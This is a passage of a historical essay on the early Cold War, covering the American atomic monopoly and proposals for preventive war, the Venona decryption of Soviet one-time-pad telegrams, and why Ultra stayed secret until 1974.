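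On those favourable assumptions, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control, and most of the population would become more willing to fight. It would not seriously impair the army's ability to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would gradually weaken the army. The Soviet Union had recently survived a war that killed about ten times as many of its people.

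The committee nevertheless favoured using the bomb early, because it was "the only means of rapidly inflicting shock and serious damage" on Soviet war production. The officers thought the bomb very valuable, but they expected it to help armies and navies win a long war rather than replace them.

There was a separate argument about whether the bombers would get through. The Air Force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, said they would. The Navy chief, Admiral Louis Denfeld, replied that too little was known about Soviet defences to justify such confidence. Denfeld wanted a larger role for aircraft carriers and so had an interest in doubting the bombers, but in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served all the Chiefs, largely agreed with him.

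### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to benefit from the monopoly was an offer to give it up in exchange for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority to own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors everywhere. No country could legally run such plants itself, so inspectors who found a secret one would know it was a violation without having to work out its purpose.

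The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and barred any country from vetoing those punishments. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

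Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its project while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge whatever happened. A softer proposal would probably have failed too, although some historians blame Baruch's insistence on removing the veto. Stalin had made the bomb his first priority ten months earlier, and he was very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors on any terms.

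### Eastern Europe and Berlin

Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 expecting the atomic bomb to make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. Soviet Foreign Minister Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement. Over the next three years communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Hungary and, in February 1948, Czechoslovakia. Truman wrote to his daughter that "things look black", but the United States did nothing to reverse the takeover in Prague.

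The one apparent success was the withdrawal of Soviet troops from northern Iran in May 1946. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but nobody has found a record of it, and the Iranian government had also promised Moscow an oil concession.

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain, where newspapers assumed they were atomic bombers, though none had been modified to carry the bomb. That July Truman also refused to hand the stockpile over to the military, telling his advisers that the weapon killed women and children and that they could not treat it like ordinary arms. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without forcing the Western powers out.

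General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, believed the atomic monopoly kept the Soviet army from invading Western Europe. But American intelligence also had reason to think an invasion unlikely because the Soviets had torn up all but one of the railway lines across eastern Germany and taken the track home as reparations, so they could not have supplied an advancing army. According to Gromyko, Stalin thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war over Berlin. He could also loosen his blockade of the city at any time if they threatened to.

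### Proposals for an ultimatum or a preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to act while it still had the monopoly. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a realistic country would destroy the atomic plants of any power that was not a firm and trusted ally before they became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. In April 1948 the American ambassador in London reported that Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, thought the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze their cities if they refused.

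The government never adopted preventive war as a policy. In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, a statement of policy towards the Soviet Union that ruled out starting a war and called for achieving American aims "by methods short of war". He repeatedly said in public that preventive war was something dictators did.

There were also practical objections. An attack in 1946 or 1947 would have used a handful of bombs against a country whose atomic plants the Americans mostly could not locate, and the Soviet army could have responded by occupying Western Europe. An ultimatum would have required years of checking that the Soviets were complying. The mistaken forecasts probably also reduced the urgency, since officials who expected no Soviet bomb before 1953 had little reason to hurry. By the time the stockpile was large enough for the attack planned in TROJAN, the monopoly was ending or had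 just ended.

Some American officials still advocated preventive war after the monopoly ended. In 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed a war to compel peace, and General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman's administration disowned both statements, and the Air Force suspended Anderson for his.

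### Whether the monopoly changed Soviet behaviour

Churchill said in March 1949 that only the American bomb had saved Europe from communism and London from bombardment. The political scientist John Mueller later argued that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace, because the memory of the Second World War and the industrial strength of the United States were enough to deter Stalin. Churchill's claim is difficult to support because nobody has shown that Stalin meant to invade. Without that evidence, Mueller's argument is also hard to test, since the absence of a war has many possible explanations.

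Another group of historians thinks the bomb mainly affected American conduct. Gar Alperovitz argued in the 1960s that it encouraged Truman to take a harder line over Eastern Europe. The failure in London fits this view, though American officials had many other reasons to object to what was happening in Poland and Romania.

The evidence seems to best fit David Holloway's view that the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because concessions would have looked like weakness. In Berlin, Stalin applied pressure that he could withdraw and did not shoot down the transport aircraft. In London and at the United Nations, his diplomats conceded almost nothing. The bomb might be used in a general war, but it gave the United States little help in a dispute over an election or a railway line. Norris (2013) makes a broader claim in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear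 Stockpile 1945-2013*, that American technical superiority throughout the arms race "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

The monopoly did save the United States money in the 1940s. Truman wanted to restrain Soviet expansion while holding the military budget to about $14 billion a year, and Moody notes that strategic air power was the one kind of strength the country thought it could afford. The United States could join the North Atlantic alliance in April 1949 without first raising the army needed to defend Western Europe. This approach depended on the Soviet Union having no atomic bomb to retaliate with.

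### What followed its loss

The Soviet test revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against developing it, and that three of the five commissioners agreed. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that opponents thought the United States could persuade others to abstain only if it abstained first. Supporters replied that the Soviets would build one anyway, and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950.

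In April 1950 officials completed NSC 68, a policy paper calling for a huge increase in military spending. Burr counts the loss of the monopoly among the reasons for the paper, and notes that the Soviets had kept their test secret partly to avoid provoking such a reaction. NSC 68 also rejected preventive war, on the grounds that an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Truman did not approve the spending until after North Korea invaded the South that June. The military budget for the year then more than tripled, from a planned $13 billion.

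Burr also thinks that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion. A Soviet record of Stalin's talks with Kim Il-sung that spring partly supports this. Stalin mentioned the bomb as one reason the Americans were unlikely to intervene, but he also mentioned the communist victory in China and his new alliance with the Chinese. American troops had also left South Korea in 1949. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even by the end of 1951. The United States had around 300 when the invasion began, far more than at any time during its monopoly.

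## Venona: reading Soviet spy messages, 1943 to 1980

Venona was an American and British programme that decrypted some of the telegrams Moscow exchanged with its spies abroad in the 1940s. It exposed many agents, including Klaus Fuchs, who had described the implosion bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government learned of the programme from its own agents within about three years of the first decryptions. The codebreakers still kept working on the old telegrams until 1980, and the American government did not publish the results until 1995.

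### The codebook and the pad

Soviet missions in the United States sent urgent messages through commercial telegraph companies, and from 1939 the US Army collected copies. Bulky material, such as photographs of stolen documents, went to Moscow by courier.

A Soviet clerk enciphered a telegram in two steps. The clerk first looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which gave a four-digit number for each entry. The clerk then added digits from a one-time pad, a set of pages of random numbers. Clerks added each digit separately without carrying, so 7 + 8 gave 5 instead of 15. If a word's code number was 2714 and the next digits on the pad were 5839, the clerk sent 7543. The receiver subtracted the same digits and looked up the results in the codebook. Only the sender and the receiver were supposed to have copies of the pad, and they were supposed to use each page once.

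A pad protects a message completely if its numbers are random, secret and never reused. Someone who intercepts 7543 cannot tell whether the original number was 2714, enciphered with the pad number 5839, or 6021, enciphered with 1522. All four-digit numbers are equally likely, so even a stolen codebook does not help.

Moscow relied on this. In June 1941 Finnish troops took a partly burned KGB codebook from the Soviet consulate at Petsamo. (Historians use "KGB", a later name, for the Soviet civilian intelligence service of the 1940s as well.) Benson and Warner (1996) report in *Venona* that a Soviet agent warned before the end of that year that the Germans were trying to exploit a captured codebook, but the KGB did not replace the Petsamo one until late 1943.

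### The duplicated pages

The KGB made the mistake when it produced the pads. For a few months in early 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union, its cryptographic centre printed more than 35,000 pages twice. No outsider has established why. Workers bound the copies into different pads, often with different page numbers, so a trade official in Washington and a KGB officer in New York could use the same page, each believing it was unique.

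Suppose two clerks use the same pad number, 5839, for different words:

| | First telegram | Second telegram | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code number | 2714 | 6021 | 6793 |
| Pad number | 5839 | 5839 | 0000 |
| Number sent | 7543 | 1850 | 6793 |

The subtraction also treats each digit separately, so 5 − 8 gives 7. A codebreaker who has only the bottom row can subtract 1850 from 7543 and get 6793, which is also the difference between the two code numbers because the pad cancels out.

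The codebreaker still does not know either code number, but a correct guess at one now gives the other. If the first is 2714, the second must be 6021, and the pad number must have been 5839. If 6021 is common in other telegrams, the guess is probably right. Common code numbers often stood opposite each other, so the same differences recurred and gave the codebreakers a starting point.

On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier, began sorting thousands of Soviet telegrams at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence had ordered the work, apparently because he feared that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. Grabeel and her colleagues found that the telegrams used five cipher systems. One was for trade, mainly American wartime supplies, and accounted for more than half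 the telegrams. They later learned that the other four belonged to the Soviet foreign ministry, the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and naval intelligence.

That autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found evidence in the trade telegrams that pad pages had been duplicated. Some of his colleagues thought two uses of a page were too few to break anything. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and others found a way to match trade pages with pages from the system that proved to be the KGB's. They were helped by a change that May, when KGB clerks began to indicate openly which pad page they were using.

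### Rebuilding the codebook

After removing the pad, the Americans had strings of code numbers whose meanings they did not know. Meredith Gardner, a former university language teacher, did most of the work of reconstructing the codebook. Analysts compared every place a number occurred and proposed a meaning that fitted them all. They solved the code numbers for punctuation, months and numerals early because these appeared in predictable positions. Each solved word made the words around it easier to guess.

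Foreign names were especially useful to the codebreakers. When a name was not in the codebook, the clerk sent a number meaning "spell", then numbers for the letters, then a number meaning "end spell". Late in 1946 Gardner solved the table for English letters. On 20 December he read part of a two-year-old KGB telegram that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project.

Gaps in the text could mislead even a good translator. In April 1948 Gardner thought a passage in one telegram described an agent with the cover name ANTENNA. Two years later the codebreakers recovered the first 24 code numbers, which showed that the agent was describing a friend he wanted to recruit. Some gaps were permanent because the Soviets had used the pad page only once.

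Accounts differ on whether Gardner had help from captured documents. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency that took over the project in 1952, maintains that the main breaks came from analysis alone. Robert Lamphere, an FBI agent who worked with Gardner, recalled seeing a partly burned codebook in Gardner's office and wrote that it had been immensely helpful. Lamphere also said he had supplied Russian texts that FBI agents had photographed in New York in 1944. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a critical review of books on Venona, finds both the official version and parts of Lamphere's account hard to believe.

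The Petsamo codebook could have shown Gardner how such a book was arranged, but not what the codes in the telegrams of 1944 and 1945 meant, because the KGB had replaced it by then. If Lamphere's story is right, the photographed texts would have been more useful for filling in the newer codebook, but Lamphere began working full-time with Gardner only in October 1948, long after the first messages were read.

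### How much the codebreakers could read

Gardner extracted his first phrase from a KGB telegram on 31 July 1946, almost two years after it was sent from New York to Moscow on 10 August 1944. By late 1947 Army intelligence had told the FBI about the work, and by 1948 British codebreakers were working full-time at Arlington Hall.

The NSA gives the share of telegrams that the codebreakers could eventually read, at least in part:

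| Telegrams to Moscow | Share read |
|---|---|
| KGB in New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB in New York, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB in New York, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB in Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence in Washington, 1943 | About 50% |

How much the Americans could read depended mainly on how many duplicated pages were in use. Few had reached the KGB's clerks in 1942, and most were gone by 1945. The telegrams of 1942 and 1943 also used the older codebook, which was harder to reconstruct. The Americans did not break into it until 1953 and 1954. They recognised only then that it matched the Petsamo book, a copy of which an American team had found in a German castle in 1945.

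In all, the project produced about 3,000 translations, covering a small part of the Soviet traffic. The codebreakers read almost none of these messages in time to interfere with the spies' work. The exception was the KGB office in Canberra, which was still using duplicated pages in 1948. The codebreakers read some of its telegrams soon after they were sent.

### The spies it exposed

The KGB referred to its agents by cover names, so a readable telegram did not necessarily identify anyone. Gardner gave translations to the FBI, where Lamphere and other agents compared the details with personnel files, travel records and defectors' testimony.

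In the summer of 1949, investigators using the Venona messages were looking for a scientist whom the KGB had code-named REST and later CHARLES. One telegram quoted a Manhattan Project paper by Klaus Fuchs. British investigators questioned him late that year, and he confessed.

Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find people whom the translations had not yet identified. His information led it to his courier, Harry Gold, whom it arrested in May 1950. Gold's information helped identify David Greenglass, the machinist at Los Alamos, who confessed in June and named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The FBI then realised that Rosenberg matched the agent the KGB called ANTENNA and later LIBERAL. Gardner had known since 1947 that this agent's wife was called Ethel.

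Donald Maclean, the British diplomat, took longer to identify. In February 1949 American codebreakers noticed that some telegrams quoted wartime British Foreign Office messages. Soviet clerks had referred to the source in several ways, including "G" and two spellings of HOMER, and nobody was sure until March 1951 that these were all the same man. Only 36 of the telegrams the KGB in Washington sent in 1945 were readable, but six of them concerned HOMER. By early May 1951 Maclean was the only suspect left.

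Several hundred people in the United States appear in the translations as agents or contacts, and investigators never identified many of them.

### Why the translations stayed out of court

The FBI could use a translation to decide whom to watch, but prosecutors needed other evidence to convict anyone. Presenting a translation in court would have meant explaining where it came from, and defence lawyers would have asked how the codebreakers had filled the gaps in it.

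The first arrest, which set the pattern for later cases, was of Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst who matched the description of an agent called SIMA in the messages. The FBI sent bait documents through her office and arrested her in March 1949 when she was with a Soviet official and had papers in her purse. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, or possibly someone above him, forbade any mention of the translations at her trial. Lamphere testified that the first suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. Coplon was convicted twice, but higher courts overturned both verdicts.

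Fuchs, Gold and Greenglass confessed, so the government could convict them without revealing Venona. In 1951 the FBI questioned Theodore Hall, the other physicist who had described the implosion bomb to the Soviets. One telegram had given his real name, but the government never charged him, probably because it could not have made a case without revealing Venona.

The translations also had limits as evidence. The KGB sometimes reused a cover name for a different person, and its officers could exaggerate. In an internal NSA history, Benson (1995) warns that being named in the telegrams does not prove for certain that a person worked for Soviet intelligence, since some of those named were public figures whose loyalty nobody questioned.

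### Weisband and Philby

Moscow received several hints of the American codebreaking effort before it had achieved much. In 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts, prematurely, that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. His report may have prompted the KGB's change of procedure that May, which helped Phillips find the duplicated pages. Late that year American intelligence officers bought Soviet cipher papers from Finnish codebreakers, but the government made them return the papers to the Soviet embassy.

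William Weisband could give Moscow much better information. He was born in Egypt to Russian parents and had reportedly worked for the KGB since 1934. He joined the US Army's codebreaking service in 1942, and from 1945 he was in the Russian section at Arlington Hall. He was not a codebreaker, but he spoke fluent Russian, and colleagues throughout the section asked him for help with it. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists in December 1946.

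Venona helped to catch Weisband. Translations led the FBI to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker in California who had sold secrets to the KGB. In April 1950 York said that one of his wartime Soviet handlers had been a man called Bill Weisband. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband in May. He denied spying, ignored a summons to appear before a grand jury, and served a year in prison for contempt of court. The government never charged him with espionage. Benson and Warner found no definite reference to him in the telegrams, but one from 1943 described an agent called ZVENO who was taking an Italian course in Virginia before a posting to England. Weisband's movements that summer matched this description, and the NSA now identifies him as ZVENO.

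Kim Philby was a British intelligence officer and a Soviet agent. British officials briefed him on Venona before he went to Washington in the autumn of 1949 as liaison officer with the Americans. He received summaries of translations as part of his job and sometimes visited Arlington Hall. The telegrams mentioned him under the cover name STANLEY, but nobody had identified him yet.

According to notes from a KGB file that Benson and Warner cite, Philby knew by late September 1949 that investigators believed CHARLES was Fuchs. In October Moscow began advising American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. Morris and Lona Cohen, two American agents of the KGB, got away. In 1951 Philby also got a warning to Maclean, who escaped to Moscow with Guy Burgess, another British spy.

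Moscow did not rescue Fuchs, Gold or Rosenberg. If it had removed every agent under suspicion, the Americans would have realized that someone was leaking the translations, so the KGB had to weigh each rescue against the risk of exposing Philby. The FBI had a similar problem, since an arrest it could not plausibly explain could reveal Venona.

### The cipher changes of October 1948

By 1948 the Americans and British were also reading current messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, using different methods. They lost access to all of these cipher systems that year, and American codebreakers later called the loss "Black Friday".

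The accounts disagree about the date. Coldspur gives Friday 29 October 1948. PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History*, which draws on a book by the historian Stephen Budiansky, says that military, naval and police radio links switched to dummy messages on 1 November, and real ones returned the following spring with much better protection. *The Korean War*, an NSA history (Hatch and Benson, 2000), says that the systems failed over several months, none of them at the end of a week. The accounts are roughly compatible if the radio links changed around the end of October and other ciphers changed at different times that year.

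Hatch and Benson blame Weisband for the loss. Another NSA history, *Days of Bourbon*, says only that he "probably" alerted Moscow. CrimeReads blames Weisband, Philby or both, but Philby did not reach Washington until about a year after the changes.

The case against Weisband is circumstantial but fairly good. He had access to all the American work on Soviet messages, including the systems that failed, and had been there for three years. If Soviet cryptographers had found a flaw themselves, they would more likely have repaired one system than replaced so many within months. Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* reports that Clarke and other senior officers suspected a spy from the start, because the loss was too complete to be a coincidence, but had no evidence until York spoke.

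However, Weisband never confessed, and the NSA has not published a Soviet document that records what he passed on or when. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to improve its ciphers after the war. It knew that Western governments had learned about its procedures from a cipher clerk who defected in Canada in 1945. Weisband was probably the main cause of the changes, though some might have come anyway, perhaps more slowly.

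Hatch and Benson call the loss perhaps the most significant in the history of American intelligence. It left the United States unable to read high-level Soviet messages when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. But codebreakers later went through unprocessed messages from that month and found none that would have warned of the attack.

Venona survived, and Benson says Black Friday had nothing to do with Venona. The two are easy to confuse because Weisband knew about both.

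### Why a betrayed programme kept its value

Moscow could not end Venona by changing its ciphers, as Germany could have ended Ultra, because the Americans already had the important telegrams on file in Virginia. By 1947, when Weisband could have reported that the Americans were reading KGB messages, the Soviet Union had sent nearly all the telegrams that the duplicated pad pages made vulnerable, and new pads could protect only future messages.

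Moscow also could not easily tell how much damage to expect. Its cryptographers could have worked out which one-time pad pages had been duplicated, but not which telegrams the Americans had kept, how much of the codebook Gardner had rebuilt, or which cover names the FBI would eventually match to real people. Philby could report on the American work only while he was posted to Washington, and he lost that post in 1951.

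The old telegrams stayed useful because spies have long careers. In the 1950s the CIA used the translations to check what Soviet defectors told it. Fewer people were identified after that, but hundreds of new translations followed between 1960 and 1980, some from naval intelligence messages that British codebreakers first broke in 1957.

### The end of the work and the release

In 1978 the NSA decided to close Venona, and the last codebreakers stopped on 1 October 1980. The FBI, the CIA and the British had asked for it to continue as long as there was hope of identifying more agents. By then the telegrams were more than 30 years old, witnesses were hard to find, and the codebreakers had exhausted the most important material.

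Secrecy had made sense at first, even after the betrayals. Moscow did not know exactly what the Americans could read, and with a war in Korea, officials were reluctant to give up any advantage. The case for secrecy weakened with time, especially after Philby fled to Moscow in 1963. Meanwhile, Americans argued for decades about whether Rosenberg and others had been spies. President Truman dismissed the accusations against Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, as a "red herring". By June 1950 the FBI had concluded that Hiss was the agent called ALES, but Benson and Warner found no proof that anyone had told Truman about Venona. They also think intelligence officers without access to the translations came to regard the spy cases of the 1940s as hysteria, and may have underestimated Soviet espionage as a result.

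Some of the story leaked out. Newspapers reported in 1948 that a former Soviet courier, Elizabeth Bentley, had spoken of an American attempt to break "the Russian secret code". Books in the 1980s described the duplicated pads and used the name Venona. The NSA released the first 49 translations in July 1995, nearly 46 years after Philby began receiving them. Almost all were KGB telegrams about atomic espionage.

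## Why Ultra stayed secret until 1974

The public did not learn that the Allies had read Enigma until 1974, 29 years after the war ended. More than 10,000 people had worked for Bletchley Park, and all had sworn never to talk about it, according to The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection*. British officials did not expect the oaths to be enough to keep the secret.

### How officials managed the past

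In *Policing the Past*, Aldrich (2004) uses government papers to reconstruct the effort to keep Ultra secret. GCHQ, the postwar name for the Bletchley Park organisation, wanted to hide its codebreaking for ever. In July 1945 a committee of the London Signals Intelligence Board, the highest British authority on signals intelligence, decided that locking up the files would not work because the public would soon want a full account of the war. The government would instead supply one, written by official historians who would learn about Ultra and promise not to reveal it. A separate body would check their books and the memoirs of senior figures. At the end of the month the Joint Intelligence Committee told the military chiefs that the existence of such intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed".

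Winston Churchill willingly left Ultra out of his history of the war, but he wanted to print his wartime telegrams word for word. GCHQ worried that Soviet codebreakers could use them as cribs to break other British messages in the same cipher. In June 1948 the head of MI6 explained this to Churchill over dinner. Churchill was not impressed, but agreed to paraphrase the telegrams. Twenty years later officials made Donald McLachlan cut every mention of Ultra from a book on naval intelligence, which was published with asterisks marking the deletions.

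The government did not brief all its historians on Ultra. Campbell (1988), in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, reports that most of those who wrote the official volumes on strategy and campaigns knew nothing of it, so they could not recognise what they had to hide. In 1958 GCHQ discovered that one Cabinet Office historian had sent an American colleague a Churchill paper containing decrypted material, some of which was then published in the United States.

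*Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025), a post on a British defence blog, describes the search that followed. GCHQ sampled nine of the 516 Churchill files in the Cabinet Office, found three secret codebreaking papers, and eventually had 55 documents removed. In 1963 GCHQ learned that a private trust had sent another set of Churchill's papers to the Public Record Office, where staff without clearance had seen and photographed them. Officials removed the sensitive items and planned to leave unobtrusive notes in their place, because they feared somebody would notice gaps in the numbering.

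The historian Herbert Butterfield came closest to warning the public when he wrote in 1951 that governments give historians "the key to all the drawers but one" and spread the belief that the last drawer holds nothing important. Aldrich thinks Butterfield probably knew about Ultra.

### How long they expected to succeed

In 1945 officials thought hiding Ultra for even a few years would be almost impossible. Anyone who compared German and British records would see that Allied commanders had often reacted faster than a spy could have reported. In 1946 the American inquiry into Pearl Harbor revealed that the United States had broken Japanese diplomatic ciphers, and the British government feared that someone would ask about German ones.

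By 1960 officials were more confident that Ultra would stay secret. Under the fifty-year rule then in force, wartime files would not reach the Public Record Office before 1989, and the Cabinet Office suggested listing the old codewords for its successors "before memories fade". In 1968 the government cut the wait to thirty years and decided to open its wartime records in 1972.

### The reasons for silence

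A 1948 directive to official historians gave two reasons for keeping Ultra secret. One was to deny the Germans and Japanese an excuse for their defeat. After 1918 many Germans had believed that traitors at home had lost them the war, and extremists had exploited that belief. GCHQ feared that news of Ultra would let Germans say again that they were "not well and fairly beaten". The historian Michael Howard heard the same argument when officials briefed him in 1958. The fear was reasonable just after the war, but it hardly explains the secrecy of the early 1970s, when West Germany had been a NATO ally for more than fifteen years.

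The other reason was that future enemies would protect their messages better if they knew what Britain had achieved. *Postwar disclosures* (2009) recounts that this had happened between the wars, when Churchill made public some information from Soviet messages and Moscow changed its ciphers. After 1945 the Soviet Union was the most likely enemy, and it already knew about Ultra from its agent John Cairncross, but Britain could still mislead smaller countries by keeping the secret.

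American codebreakers took this danger seriously even in 1974. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director until that year, wrote a secret review of the book that revealed Ultra. His review, *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, warned that foreign governments could now judge how skilled the Allies had been in the 1940s, allow for modern computers, and reconsider their own ciphers. He did not name any that had done so. GCHQ was less worried. In 1969 it had told colleagues that an official history need not give away its methods. It was more concerned that a history would create demand for further revelations and draw attention to GCHQ's peacetime existence.

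A third explanation is that other states were still using Enigma, and there is good evidence for this in the first postwar decade. *The Last Days of the Enigma*, an NSA article by Kvetkas reprinted on the website Station HYPO, describes American work on the messages of the East German police, who used the machine in Berlin until 1955. The messages were mostly about fire damage and minor arrests, but the Americans gave them high priority. Kvetkas suspects the reason was a secret tunnel from West Berlin, built to tap communications cables in the east. Police and fire reports might have shown whether the East Germans had noticed the digging. The US Navy's bombes ran their last Enigma job in 1956.

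Britain also kept some of its bombes. *Historical background*, an edited Bletchley Park report, says that 50 went into storage and 16 went back to work after Japan surrendered, on jobs that nobody has identified. That work stopped at the end of 1945. War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed* says the stored machines survived until 1959. The known Enigma traffic therefore explains the secrecy up to the mid-1950s, but not during the following eighteen years.

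### Did Britain hand out captured machines?

A well-known story would fill that gap. In his review of the book that revealed Ultra, Kahn (1974) wrote that Britain had apparently collected as many captured Enigmas as it could and sold them to newly independent countries, whose messages it could presumably then read. He gave no source. Aldrich repeats part of the story and adds that the old machines were wearing out by the 1970s, so the secret was losing its value. But his source is a 2002 talk by Kahn, so the two accounts are not independent.

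*Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?*, a post on a German science blog, looked for documents confirming the sales but found none. Nobody could say which countries had bought the machines or which models they used, and hardly any Enigmas from Africa or the Middle East have reached museums or collectors. The only possible cases were 30 machines that ended up in Israel and one from Argentina. The post also questioned whether Britain could have read the messages after destroying its bombes, but this objection fails because Britain had kept 50 of them.

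The story remains unproven. A lack of documents is weak evidence against it, since GCHQ would have had good reason not to release them. But the secret was valuable even if Britain supplied no machines, because some governments trusted similar rotor machines. The NSA itself used rotor machines into the 1980s.

### How the secret came out

Parts of the story appeared in print before 1974 but attracted little attention. In 1967 Władysław Kozaczuk revealed in a book published in Warsaw that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma before the war. The same year Kahn's *The Codebreakers*, a long popular history, mentioned in passing that the Allies had been reading Enigma messages by 1945. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had obtained Hans-Thilo Schmidt's documents, published an account that Coldspur says was a response to a distorted French version from 1967. *The German Enigma Cipher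 Machine* notes that the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge disclosed the break in a volume of memoirs, also in 1973.

By then the British government had itself begun to plan a disclosure. In 1968 Kim Philby published memoirs that made British intelligence look foolish. Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, and Dick White, a former head of SIS, thought that an official history of wartime intelligence would repair its reputation. White proposed to describe what commanders had learned but keep secret how the codebreakers had learned it. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, approved the project in July 1969 but left open whether to publish it. Edward Heath, his successor, had doubts but let it go ahead in 1971. Harry Hinsley and his colleagues eventually wrote the history.

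J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who had helped run captured German spies as double agents, hastened the disclosure of Ultra by publishing a book about that work in 1972. The security services wanted to prosecute him, but the foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, who had been his pupil, refused. Masterman published in the United States, where the Official Secrets Act did not apply. He did not mention Ultra, but Campbell points out that a careful reader could tell that the British must have had some reliable way of checking what German intelligence believed.

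Frederick Winterbotham, an RAF officer who had organised the delivery of Ultra to commanders, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Campbell says that Winterbotham broke an oath he had himself administered to recruits. Coldspur says that the Joint Intelligence Committee had given him some approval, and *Ultra revelations* says that the government relaxed its ban somewhat that spring. These claims are compatible on Aldrich's account, in which many intelligence officers objected but the government decided not to stop him, partly because others were about to reveal the secret anyway. The journalist Anthony Cave Brown was well advanced with a book that covered Ultra.

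### What Winterbotham got wrong

Winterbotham wrote mostly from memory and had never been a codebreaker. Kahn thought the book essential but warned that Winterbotham wrote as though Ultra alone had won the war. Winterbotham also credited the original break to information from a Polish worker in an Enigma factory, rather than to the work of Rejewski and his colleagues. Coldspur traces this story to the French book of 1967.

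Tordella found many technical errors in Winterbotham's book. Winterbotham described a single decoding device called the "bronze goddess", a name unknown to the dozens of Bletchley veterans Tordella knew. There were in fact hundreds of bombes, and none decoded messages. Winterbotham also wrongly claimed that the Japanese navy used Enigma, and implied that Hitler's orders went through Enigma, when the German high command used other machines. Tordella called it "most helpful" that the book was so bad.

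Some errors came from Bletchley Park itself. Winterbotham implied that decrypts had enabled the navy to find the battleship *Bismarck* in 1941, and many of his wartime colleagues believed the same. Officers who had been on duty at the Admiralty later told the writer Ronald Lewin that Ultra had not affected the search, and Lewin concluded that the decrypts had arrived too late. Secrecy had prevented the codebreakers from comparing what they knew with what the navy knew.

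### What the silence cost

For almost thirty years military historians wrote about the war without knowing about Ultra, one of the main reasons for Allied decisions. Sir John Slessor, a former head of the RAF, said he had pressed for twenty years to have the ban on disclosing it lifted. Meanwhile witnesses died, and Campbell reports that Ministry of Defence staff destroyed some irreplaceable files in the name of security. The codebreakers had also thrown away much of their material. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1996), they often destroyed the original decrypts of Japanese military attaché messages once they had written reports from them.

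The first decrypts became available in 1977, but GCHQ started its own release programme only in 1994, according to an interview with its former historian Tony Comer in *Profiles in intelligence* (Lomas, 2022). Until then veterans had to rely largely on memory. In *Records and Memory* (2025), Comer compares accounts of the surprise German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. Forty years later, one analyst recalled a meeting whose participants suspected an attack but decided not to pass on the warning, a decision he thought had cost lives. The internal history he helped to write in 1945 instead explains that the Germans were using their radios very little and that Bletchley had broken the main army key in the west only three times in November.

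Secrecy also kept Colossus hidden, though it was one of the first electronic computers. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built it to attack the Lorenz machine, which enciphered the German high command's teleprinter messages. Lorenz represented each letter as five on-or-off signals and added a stream of apparently random signals generated by twelve wheels. Colossus read an intercepted message from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted how often a particular pattern appeared for each trial setting of some of the wheels. The pattern appeared about half the time when the setting was wrong and slightly more often when it was right.

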